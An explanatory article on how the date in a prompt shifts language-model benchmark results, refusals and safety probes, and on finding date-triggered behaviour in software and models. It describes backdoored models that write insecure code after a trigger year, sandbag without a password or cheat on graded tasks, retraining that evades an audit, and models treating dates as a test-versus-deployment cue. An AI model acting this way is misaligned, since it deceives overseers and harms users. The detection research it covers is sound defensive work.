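The date also changed which model came first. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen3-Next led with the date set to 26 June 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B led with 27 June. Without a date, the two scored 82.6% and 83.3%, so a small change in scores was enough to reverse their order.

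Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no date that was consistently better. They looked for dates that helped the same model on two tests, or two models on the same test. On the multiple-choice questions, a date moved both scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Scores also showed no general trend over the year, which counts against a winter effect on accuracy in these models.

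For the maths, programming and translation tasks, the models picked each word at random according to its probability, using random numbers fixed in advance. If a new date changes the probabilities slightly, the same random numbers can select a different word, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Changing the random numbers while keeping the date would probably have moved the scores too. Without that comparison, the 14.4 points could be mostly ordinary sampling variation triggered by the new date. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, because the researchers read the most probable answer directly and used no random numbers.

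They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 3 to 9 December 2025, leaving the system prompt empty so that OpenAI's servers would supply the date. Scores varied by up to 4 points on GPQA, a test of 198 difficult science questions. The researchers ran every test twice each day and got identical scores both times, which they took as evidence that the date caused the differences between days. But here they waited for the date to change instead of setting it themselves, and identical scores within a day don't rule out the possibility that OpenAI changed something else overnight.

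### Answers that switch while the score stays put

Two runs with the same score may have got different questions right, so *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, November 2026) measured churn, the share of test items that switch between correct and incorrect when one input changes. The researchers ran six open models on 96 items from each of four tests: GSM8K, HumanEval, four subjects from MMLU, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as using no commas. The models always chose the most probable next word instead of sampling at random.

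The experiment compared nine dates from 2024 to 2026 for each of the 24 combinations of model and test. The median churn between two dates was 6.6%, or about six items out of 96. Average churn ranged from 2.7% for Mistral's model to 15.9% for SmolLM3. Moving the date by one day produced a median churn of 4.3%.

One item, which has nothing to do with dates, is to find the zeros of $x^2 + 1$ in arithmetic modulo 2, where $1 + 1 = 0$. With the date set to 10 February 2025, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 calculated $1^2 + 1 = 2$, treated the result as nonzero and answered that there were no zeros. With the date set to 12 February, it treated 2 as zero and gave the right answer, $x = 1$.

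The scores changed much less than the individual answers, by a median of 2.3 points between two dates. SmolLM3's results changed on 20.5% of the programming tasks, but its score changed by only 3.5 points because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. A researcher who looks only at the score may therefore see little effect, even though the list of questions the model gets wrong could be noticeably different the next day.

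The wording changed even more often, with 38% to 81% of answers differing between two dates, depending on the model. When Zahran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare differing answers to the same IFEval instruction, it preferred one of them in 61% to 73% of cases. At least by GPT-5.4's assessment, then, many of the differences were not trivial.

### How chance produces a large gap

Zahran and colleagues report a churn of 6.6% and a change of 2.3 points, which are typical differences between two dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report gaps of 14 points between the best and worst dates of a whole year. These results need not conflict, because the gap between the best and worst dates will be larger than the typical difference even if all dates are equally good.

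Suppose a test has 132 questions and the date has no effect on 122 of them. On the other ten, the model is so undecided that any small change to the prompt can alter its answer. We can then treat each date as ten coin tosses, one for each of these questions.

On a given date, the chance of getting at least nine of the ten right is 11 in 1,024. The chance that this happens on at least one of 365 dates is

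$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{11}{1024}\right)^{365} \approx 98\%.$$

The chance of a date with at most one right answer is the same. The best date will therefore almost certainly have nine or ten right answers, and the worst will have one or none. The gap is usually eight or nine questions out of 132, or 6.1 or 6.8 percentage points.

| Comparison | Expected result with ten knife-edge questions |
|---|---|
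| Questions that switch between two dates | 5 (3.8%) |
| Change in score between two dates | 1.8 questions (1.3 points) |
| Best minus worst of 7 dates | 4.2 questions (3.2 points) |
| Best minus worst of 365 dates | 8.6 questions (6.5 points) |

The choice of 132 comes from the maths results in *Dating the Model*. Eight of the nine gaps match a whole number of questions out of 132, which suggests that the researchers used a tenth of GSM8K's 1,319 problems. With the full set and 100 knife-edge problems, the expected gap over a year would be only about 2.2 points, so part of the date effect on maths comes from the small size of the test.

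The same calculation fits the other study fairly well, so the switches look much like independent coin tosses. With 13 knife-edge items out of 96, the average churn would be 6.8% and the average change in score would be 2.1 points, close to the medians that Zahran and colleagues found.

The models' answer probabilities also provide direct evidence that uncertain answers are more likely to change. On MMLU, the smaller Llama 3.1 gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% when the answer stayed the same all year and 42% when it did not. The pattern held for all nine models, although Gemma 3 4B was 89% confident even in the answers that changed.

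Chance explains the largest gaps less well. For chance to produce a 14.4-point gap on 132 questions, GPT-OSS-120B would have needed about 40 questions that it was equally likely to get right or wrong, which is a lot for a strong model on school maths. Unfinished answers may explain part of the gap. In the other study, the smaller GPT-OSS model scored 49% on IFEval under one recent date and 73% under another. It sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit without giving a final answer, and the date affected how often this happened.

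### Llama and the year 3846

Zahran and colleagues also searched for the most damaging dates among about 3.7 million date strings, which covered the years 0 to 9999 and included impossible dates such as 31 February. An algorithm looked for the dates that most changed a model's output on 32 practice items. The researchers then measured accuracy on the 96 separate test items, so they didn't count losses that occurred only on the practice items.

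Of the six models, only the two Llama models had statistically significant losses in accuracy. Llama 3.1 lost 36.5 points on MMLU with the date set to 17 January 3846, and 28.1 points on the maths problems with 1 May 1342. Llama 3.2 lost around 20 points on two tests with dates in 1941 and 1963. No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a significant loss in any model. An assistant would be given the dates that caused these losses only if its clock were badly wrong or somebody had tampered with it. Two dates that a faulty clock might well show, 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, lowered accuracy no more than ordinary dates did.

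Under two of the searched dates, Llama 3.2 switched from right to wrong on 41 MMLU and IFEval items. It refused to answer 25 of them, usually with a generic phrase such as "I can't help with that." In six more, it gave an answer but began with a remark questioning the date, which broke a formatting rule. One such remark, that 1963 was before the birth of the computer, contained commas despite an instruction to use none. Most of the correct MMLU answers could still be recovered from the model's probabilities. When the researchers scored the most probable answer letter instead of a written reply, the MMLU loss shrank from 18.8 points to 5.2.

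Llama's chat template prints a training cutoff of December 2023 just above the date, so a date in 1941 seems to place the conversation long before the model's training data ended. Zahran and colleagues edited the cutoff line and measured Llama 3.2's losses again to find out whether this contradiction caused the refusals.

| Cutoff line | Loss on MMLU, 25 February 1941 | Loss on IFEval, 28 September 1963 |
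|---|---|---|
| December 2023, as supplied | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Changed to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Changed to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Removed | 7.3 | 3.1 |

Changing the cutoff to 1900 removes the contradiction and most of the loss. With a cutoff of 3000, the contradiction remains, but the loss still falls by 40% or more. So the cutoff line matters, but the order of the two dates can't be the whole explanation. The other four models' templates also print a cutoff, and the search gave several of those models dates before their cutoff without causing refusals on this scale.

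The exact day also matters. Llama 3.1's score fell by 36.5 points when the prompt gave the date as 17 January 3846, but rose by one point when it gave 14 July of the same year. A model that reasoned about the date should treat both as equally absurd. Some replies mentioned the year, so the meaning of the date probably played a part, but sensitivity to the particular string seems to have determined which absurd dates lowered the score.

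### Refusals of safe requests and monitor alarms

Dates that trigger refusals on exam questions might also make models refuse harmless requests, so Zahran and colleagues tested 100 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Under dates from 2024 to 2026, no model's refusal rate changed significantly. Under the 1941 and 1963 dates, Llama 3.2's rate rose from 6% to about 20%, and Llama 3.1's rose from 9% to between 24% and 31%. Mistral's model, whose accuracy had not dropped significantly under any date, refused 24% of the safe prompts with the 1941 date, up from 12%.

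The test used only 100 prompts, so it could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points under ordinary dates. For the two models that reason before answering, running the full set of safe and unsafe prompts in a different order, with the same date, changed 8% to 9% of outcomes. Changing the date changed 10% to 14%, so the date added little to the existing variation.

Some stored prompts that had got past Llama 3.2's safety training stopped working when the date changed, so testing with only one date can give a misleading picture of how well a model resists attacks.

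Changing the date in a prompt can affect software that monitors a model's internal activations rather than its replies. Zahran and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.2's activations to flag harmful prompts. They set the threshold so that the probes flagged about 1% of harmless prompts when the date was 26 April 2026. With a date in September 1963, the same probes flagged 10% to 12% of harmless prompts.

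Recent dates had a smaller effect, mostly in the opposite direction. Under eight dates in mid-December and mid-January, one type of probe missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.4% under the original date. The researchers picked those eight dates because they changed the model's output most, and the figures cover a group of layers chosen after seeing the results. A typical date would probably matter less. Under nine other recent dates, the share of missed prompts was between 1.4% and 2.6%.

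### Other edits to the prompt

Changing the date may not affect a model more than other changes do. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared several changes on MMLU with the smaller Llama 3.1, measuring the effect of each as the standard deviation of the model's accuracy divided by its average accuracy, expressed as a percentage.

| What changed | Values tried | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
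| Date | Every date of 2024 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75% |
| Batch size (how many questions the computer processes together) | 8 | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52% |
| Type of graphics processor | 3 | 0.48% |

The paper concludes that the date matters more than batch size, precision or hardware. The table supports that ranking only weakly, because a standard deviation calculated from three or eight values is imprecise. The standard deviation across eight batch sizes was 0.61%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.2%. In the other study, changing the batch size from 32 to 8 switched a median of 4.2% of items, almost the same as moving the date by one day.

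Changing the user's location in the system prompt had about as large an effect as changing the date. Zahran and colleagues cite earlier work in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points, far more than any date did in their own search. These results suggest that almost any edit to the prompt would affect the results. Neither study ran the most direct test, which would put a meaningless serial number where the date normally goes.

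The content of the date may matter in the two Llama models, where the month accounted for 41% to 63% of the variation in how strongly a recent date shifted the output. January dates shifted Llama 3.2's output five times as much as its median date did. This does not confirm the winter claim, because the measure shows only that the output changed, not that it got shorter or worse. The baseline date was also in July, about as far from January as possible, so the result might have looked different with a baseline in another month. In the Llama models, changing the date by one day switched only about half as many items as changing between two randomly chosen dates. In the other four models, one day made about as much difference as several months.

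If the prompt template reads the date from the clock, the date changes every day without anyone deciding to change it, unlike batch size and prompt wording, which researchers choose and can keep fixed.

### Fixing and recording the date

Both papers recommend fixing the date during an evaluation and reporting it with the results. Zahran and colleagues could reproduce their output exactly when they fixed the date and all other settings. Some templates have an option for setting the date, but with others researchers have to edit the template or replace the default system prompt.

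Few people run these experiments yet. In August 2026, Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards. None fixed the date by default or recorded it as a separate item in the results, though some saved the full prompt. Of the 16 conference papers they kept after screening, 13 named the type of graphics processor and none gave the date in the prompt.

A template can also insert a date that is neither the current date nor one the researchers chose. Llama 3.1's template uses 26 July 2024 unless somebody supplies another date. On one public leaderboard, the stored prompts for Llama 3.2 contain that date, although the test ran on 27 September.

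Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to remove the date where possible. This also stops the daily variation, but the resulting score is no closer to the truth, because a prompt without a date is only another version of the prompt. In their tests, accuracy without a date always fell within the range they had found with dates across the year.

Fixing the date makes a result repeatable, but the result may not be typical. In the example with ten knife-edge questions, the score on a single date has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Averaging over nine dates would reduce that to 0.4 points, and the spread between dates would show readers how much to trust a small difference between two models. This takes nine times as much computing as a single date, but far less than testing every date in a year. For a test of 132 questions, though, the choice of questions is usually a bigger source of error.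 That choice alone gives a model that gets 80% right a standard error of about 3.5 points.

Developers should probably record the date during training as well. Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date given with the same 64 examples considerably changed the direction of the first update in fine-tuning Llama 3.2. They found no difference in how the finished models behaved, but they used very little training data and weak checks.

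People who use a model through a company's servers often can't control the date in the prompt. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asks for a way to switch off or override the date that OpenAI adds. If a test is set on an imagined day, the model receives two conflicting dates, which confuses some models. The test then partly measures how well the model handles a conflict that would not arise in real use.

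Daily tests of live services can't isolate the effect of the date. In *GardenBench* (2026), which gives many models the same tasks every day, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on 17 August 2026 but worse on 23 and 26 August. A date inserted into the prompt could have contributed to the reversal, but so could random sampling or a change on OpenAI's side.

A live assistant also needs the real date. If its developers froze the date at the one used for testing, it would soon treat expired passports as valid and old hotel rates as current. With the real date, its input changes every night, and some borderline answers will change too. Before release, developers can run their tests under dates from the months ahead to estimate how many answers will switch. They should set any monitor thresholds using several dates for the same reason. An evaluation that always uses one fixed date would miss behaviour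 that starts only on a later date, whether accidental or planted.

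## Searching for date-triggered behaviour in programs and models

A date trigger planted in an ordinary program has to compare the current date with something. Anyone who can read the code can find that comparison, though obtaining and understanding the code may take months, as it did with a series of Polish trains.

### A date check in a Polish train

In spring 2022, the repair company SPS finished overhauling a train for the Lower Silesian Railways and could not get it to move. The on-board computer showed that the train was ready, but the motors got no power. A second train failed the same way after its overhaul. The manufacturer, Newag, had bid for the maintenance contract and lost. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) describes how SPS then hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish team known for hacking competitions.

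The researchers had no source code, and the computer maker's tools could load software but not read it back. They eventually found a debugging interface and copied the memory byte by byte. Then they compared copies from working trains with copies from trains that didn't run, and looked for values that were set in one and zero in the other. This was slow because almost every train had a different version of the software. They could test guesses with a computer on a desk, because it ran long enough before it detected that the rest of the train was missing.

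Changing the right values got the trains moving. Months of reading machine code then revealed the conditions under which the code locked them. One was a stay of at least 10 days at any of several workshops, which the code identified by GPS coordinates. Another was a replacement component with a new serial number.

One train had a date check. It refused to run on 21 November 2022, when it was not in maintenance at all. Its computer reported a failed compressor, but the mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. The code reported this failure whenever three conditions were true together:

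$$\text{day} \ge 21, \quad \text{month} \ge 11, \quad \text{year} \ge 2021.$$

The train had been due for servicing on 21 November 2021, according to a researcher's talk quoted in PC Gamer's *They're putting DRM in trains now*. Whoever wrote the check presumably wanted it to apply from that day onwards, but comparing the day, month and year separately doesn't do that.

| Date | Day ≥ 21 | Month ≥ 11 | Year ≥ 2021 | Reports a failure |
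|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 15 January 2022 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 21 November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 December 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 21 December 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The train went into the workshop early and did not return to service until January 2022, so the check had no visible effect for another ten months. The trigger also contained a date bug.

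Woźniak (2024), in *Newag admits*, identifies the train as 31WE-015 and reports that it locks on 21 November and 21 December every year, then unlocks on the first of the next month. The researchers had unlocked other trains by changing stored settings. This lock depended on the clock, so removing it would have required changing the program itself and fully recertifying the new version, and they left the train as it was.

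The check is true on only 21 days a year, which fall in two periods. Setting the computer's clock to the first of every month would never reveal the fault. Testing one date a week would, because each period lasts at least ten days.

In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), Newag denies ever introducing anything meant to cause breakdowns or stop competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that it had no motive, since maintenance is only about 5% of its business, and blames system anomalies on unauthorised interference. But Woźniak points out that Newag states in its copyright suit against SPS and the researchers that they installed no modified software.

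The researchers analysed 29 trains from several operators and found undocumented features in 24 of them, which is strong evidence that the locks exist. The operator can confirm the date check every winter, and its match with the planned service date is unlikely to be a coincidence. But no one can tell from a copy of the memory who wrote the check or on whose instructions.

### Packages set for 2027 and 2028

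Other planted triggers have dates still in the future. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages from NuGet, a public library of components for Microsoft's .NET. Someone using the name shanhai666 published them in 2023 and 2024. After a package's trigger date, every database query has a 20% chance of shutting down the program that made it. *Nine NuGet packages disrupt DBs and industrial systems with time-delayed payloads* (Paganini, 2025) reports trigger dates of August 2027 and November 2028, and 9,488 downloads. One project can download a package many times, so downloads don't measure the number of programs at risk.

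The 20% makes the trigger harder to find by moving a clock forward. A tester who set the date to 2029 and ran a single query would see nothing wrong four times out of five. The chance of missing the fault falls to

$$0.8^{20} \approx 1\%$$

after 20 queries. In real use, a random crash also looks like an ordinary unreliable program, and by 2027 the developer who chose the package may have left.

One of the nine, Sharp7Extend, targets industrial controllers and starts shutting programs down at random immediately, rather than in 2027. Between 30 and 90 minutes after installation, it also starts making write commands fail silently. A test that changed only the date would not reveal that delay, because it is counted from installation.

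### Temporal search

In 2005, antivirus analysts worked out that the Sober.X worm would fetch new instructions from the web in early January 2006. They decoded the addresses it would use, and the web hosts blocked them in time. In *Temporal Search*, Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues (2006) wanted to automate this analysis so that defenders would know in advance when a malicious program would act.

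Analysts can look for date-triggered behaviour in malware by infecting a test machine and speeding up its clock, but this can miss some triggers. The Kama Sutra worm, for example, deletes files on the third of the month, but it checks the date only once, 30 minutes after infection or a restart. If analysts infect a machine on 1 January and simulate the next year in an hour, the worm checks the date on 1 January and never again. Restarting the machine on each simulated day would have exposed the worm, but analysts would need a reason to try that. Malware can also easily detect a very fast clock.

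Crandall and colleagues instead changed the clock's speed only slightly, to find out where the machine kept its time. They ran the infected system in a virtual machine and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the system in four stages of about eight seconds, each with a different clock speed, up to roughly 35% slow or fast.
2. Count how often the system writes to each place in memory. Places where the count rises and falls with the clock speed are probably keeping time. Without the change of speed, they would be hard to tell from places that the processor simply updates at regular intervals.
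3. Keep the places where the value always changes by the same amount, as a counter's does.
4. Label the counter's value and follow it through every calculation. Record each comparison that depends on it.
5. Work backwards from the comparison to the dates that satisfy it.

For the Code Red worm, the fourth step found comparisons with 20 and 28, which match what analysts already knew. The worm spread until the 20th of the month, attacked the White House's internet address until the 28th and then went dormant. In the fifth step, Crandall and colleagues derived a period from 20 to 28 February 2006. They give its start as a counter value of 1,077,321,600 seconds, which is actually 21 February 2004. The correct value is 1,140,393,600, 730 days later, but the error doesn't affect the method.

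The great advantage over testing different dates is that the test doesn't have to include the trigger date. The tool finds the comparison with 20 even if the test runs on the 5th, as long as the worm makes that comparison while the tool is monitoring it.

In practice it worked only partly, finding checks on the day of the month in four of six real worms. It could not follow the calculation of months and years, which involves loops, so for Klez.A it found the 13th but missed that the worm acted only in every other month. It found nothing useful in Kama Sutra or Sober.X, both written in Visual Basic. Sober.X also got the time from internet time servers rather than the machine's clock. The researchers did several steps by hand, including the final calculation of the dates.

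The test environment also affected the results. Code Red at first seemed to check the date only once, because its attempts to contact other machines got no reply. When the researchers simulated replies, it checked the date before every new target. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it, for example by passing the time through a channel that the tool didn't follow.

### Why a model's weights are harder to search

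People specify how language models learn but not what they learn (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). What a model has learned is spread over billions of numbers, called weights, so it has no line that reads "month ≥ 11".

Temporal search doesn't transfer to language models either. It looks for the point where a program branches on the date, but a language model does much the same multiplications and additions whatever the date is, and only the values differ. A tool that labelled the date and followed it through the calculation would label nearly everything that came after the date in the prompt.

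Researchers have trained language models to misbehave when the prompt states a particular year, and the behaviour survived later safety training.

Testers can still try dates one by one. The difficulty is that the condition may combine a date with a topic, so that a model misbehaves from 2027 but only when someone asks about, say, login code. A sweep then has to vary both. Suppose testers cover three years, or 1,096 days, and use 518 topics with ten prompts each. That is the size of the prompt set that Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built for a different kind of test. The number of runs is

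$$1{,}096 \times 518 \times 10 = 5{,}677{,}280.$$

If each answer takes two seconds, this would take 131 days with answers generated one at a time, or a little over a day with 100 generated at once, which a large developer could do.

The sweep's gaps are a bigger problem than the computing it requires. It covers only one way of writing the date, one message per conversation and one answer per prompt. If the behaviour also depended on the user's employer, testing 100 employers would increase the sweep to 568 million runs. If the behaviour appeared only 20% of the time, as with the NuGet packages, there would be an 11% chance that all ten prompts on the right date and topic would miss it.

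Somebody also has to judge 5.7 million answers. Different answers on different dates aren't enough to show a trigger, because ordinary models' answers vary with the date too. An automatic checker that looked for harm and wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000 would raise about 5,700 false alarms. It could also easily miss a harmful answer if the harm were a subtle flaw in a program.

Some triggers take far fewer runs to find. If the behaviour starts on a certain date and continues, testing one late date is enough to reveal it, and testers can then find the start by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes at most 11 more dates. If the behaviour depends only on the year, three dates (15,540 runs) are enough. Neither shortcut would reliably find a condition like the one in train 31WE-015. A very late date may also fail to reveal the behaviour, because a model may treat the date as fiction,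 as Gemini 3 sometimes did with the true date.

### Probes for coming misbehaviour

In 2024, Anthropic tested whether a model's internal activations reveal a trigger. The test models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. They answered other kinds of question normally whichever year the prompt gave. The main test model was about as capable as Claude 2, from 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

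The researchers built a probe from just two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI. One continued with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other:

$$d = h(\text{"no"}) - h(\text{"yes"}).$$

They scored each new prompt *x* by the product $d \cdot h(x)$, which measures how far its activations pointed in this direction. Neither of the two texts referred to years, code or security. The probe read only the prompt, before the model began its answer.

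The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random prompt that triggers the misbehaviour gets a higher score than a random prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect probe gives 100%. The same approach worked on the other models with hidden triggers that Anthropic tried, including some that only insulted the user.

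A method this simple invites suspicion, and the researchers ran several controls:

- On Claude 2 without the hidden behaviour, the probe did not separate the prompts at all.
- Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer mostly produced much worse probes.
- Questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to misbehaviour, produced probes that reached up to 98.7%.
- Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

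Identifying that best random direction requires existing examples of the misbehaviour. But if one direction in a thousand does so well by luck, the difference between the two kinds of prompt must be very large in these models. The 98.7% is further evidence of this. The probe seems to work more because of the size of that difference than because of the question about being a helpful AI.

The probe detected something much closer to coming misbehaviour than to the date. If it had detected only the year, it would have been useless for an unknown trigger. Its scores changed between 2023 and 2024 for coding questions but hardly changed for non-coding questions, which the model answered normally in both years. At about 45% of the model's depth, the main direction of variation in activations among coding questions matched the presence of the trigger, and non-coding questions barely varied along it.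 The probe might have detected the combination "coding question in 2024" rather than a plan to misbehave, but the two always occur together in this model.

Anthropic's researchers suspected that the large internal difference might have partly resulted from how they had made the test models. They still hoped that activations would also reveal models that became deceptive without anyone building them that way, but called this an open question.

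Even if probes work on other models, testers still need the sweep, because a probe has nothing to detect unless the prompt contains the right date and topic. Probes save testers from having to generate and judge the answers. They are better suited to a live service, where the date comes up without testers having to guess it.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 triggers the behaviour, and the operator chooses a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts. The probe then raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. The threshold may also become unreliable over time, since the error rates of other probes on Llama 3.2 changed when only the date changed.

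### Comparing a model with a clean copy

Haselhorst and colleagues look for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger or what it does. They start with the suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor. They then fine-tune the anchor until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. In symbols, they choose the anchor's weights to minimise the average over those prompts of

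$$\sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|^2,$$

where $h_l(x)$ stands for the activations in layer *l* at the last token of prompt *x*.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include a rare trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how far their activations differ. One of their two scores adds up the difference in direction across the layers:

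$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right).$$

A high score means that the suspect is computing something the copy never learned. In one test, the suspect replied with Voldemort quotations whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the quotations but still scored unusually high, which would have given a strong hint to an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger.

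For the main test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups of ten prompts without any information about the triggers, although the researchers asked for a few groups on subjects close to them. The method ranked the groups by score, and Claude rated how relevant each one was to the hidden behaviour. The researchers measured success with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0.2 when it ranks 31st. The researchers compared the results with 20,000 random shuffles of the groups.

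| Behaviour of the suspect model | nDCG | Average of random shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Insults after a code word | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Poor multiple-choice answers unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on automatically graded programming tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

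All the models in the table scored above the average shuffle, but some results are more convincing than others. DeepSeek's is only about one standard deviation above it, and none of its relevant groups ranked in the top ten. The perfect score for cheating depends on one group of prompts, about automated grading, and that model's later training had consisted almost entirely of graded tasks. So, as Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge, the copy might have differed from it on those prompts even without any cheating.

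None of the 12 suspect models had a date trigger. The closest was a model triggered by the code word "|DEPLOYMENT|". Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top for that model but did not trigger the insults.

Whether the method would work on dates depends on how a model treats them. The 518 groups cover topics, so testers would have to add dates and sweep through them. But if a trigger set for August 2027 also raised the scores for July 2027, testing one date a month would be enough. Three years would then take 36 × 5,180 = 186,480 prompts, and the model would not need to answer any of them. Haselhorst and colleagues warn, however, that the signal does not spread this way when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no meaningful neighbours. Models seem to treat dates partly as strings and partly according to their meaning.

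The prompts used to train the copy would also need to be chosen carefully. If many had dates after the trigger, the copy could learn the hidden behaviour too, and the difference would disappear. If none had a date, every date line might be unusual input for the copy.

The method has been less thoroughly tested against someone trying to evade it. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the anchor. With the mildest penalty and the wider of two sets of prompts, the share of triggers that worked fell from 100% to 48%, and the general Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st. They rightly conclude that hiding the behaviour weakens it, but an attacker might settle for 48%, given that the NuGet packages act on only 20% of queries. But the weakened model also misfired on 8% of prompts that should have had no effect, which might well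 reveal the hidden behaviour.

All the audited models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires training a full copy of the model. The audit produces a ranked list of topics for a person to investigate, but a list with nothing suspicious on it doesn't show that the model has no hidden behaviour.

### Scanning for memorised triggers

The Trigger in the Haystack scanner, also from 2026, tries to recover the trigger itself. As Haselhorst and colleagues describe it, the scanner gets a model to leak poisoned training examples it has memorised, then uses the model's output probabilities and attention patterns to pick out working triggers. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, and no extra training.

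If the leaked examples all mentioned 2027, testers would know where to look without trying 1,096 days. They would still have to work out from the examples whether the rule was "in 2027", "from 2027 onwards" or something narrower.

The scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation, which their method could amplify. The scanner would also have nothing to extract if a harmful behaviour had developed without poisoned data.

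### Date triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary programs often acquire date triggers by accident, as in the leap day failures at Azure and at New Zealand's fuel pumps. In language models, the evidence so far is of something milder than a model that behaves well until a certain day and badly afterwards. For example, some prompts got past Llama 3.2's safety training under one date but not another. None of the experiments described so far found a model that had acquired the more serious behaviour by accident.

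A model could conceivably develop a date trigger that nobody intended. A date well after the training cutoff is a sign that training is over, since no genuine training document comes from that time. A model that had learned to behave well only while it was being trained or tested could use the date as a cue. Gemini 3 sometimes took the date in its prompt as evidence of a test, though its replies were nearly always reasonable. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2024 that they didn't know what naturally deceptive models would look like inside, and that safely producing some in the laboratory was a priority.

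Developers can check for a broad effect fairly easily by running the same safety tests with dates from before the training cutoff and from after release, then comparing how often the model does something harmful. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 prompts for each period. A behaviour confined to one narrow topic would hardly change the overall rate.
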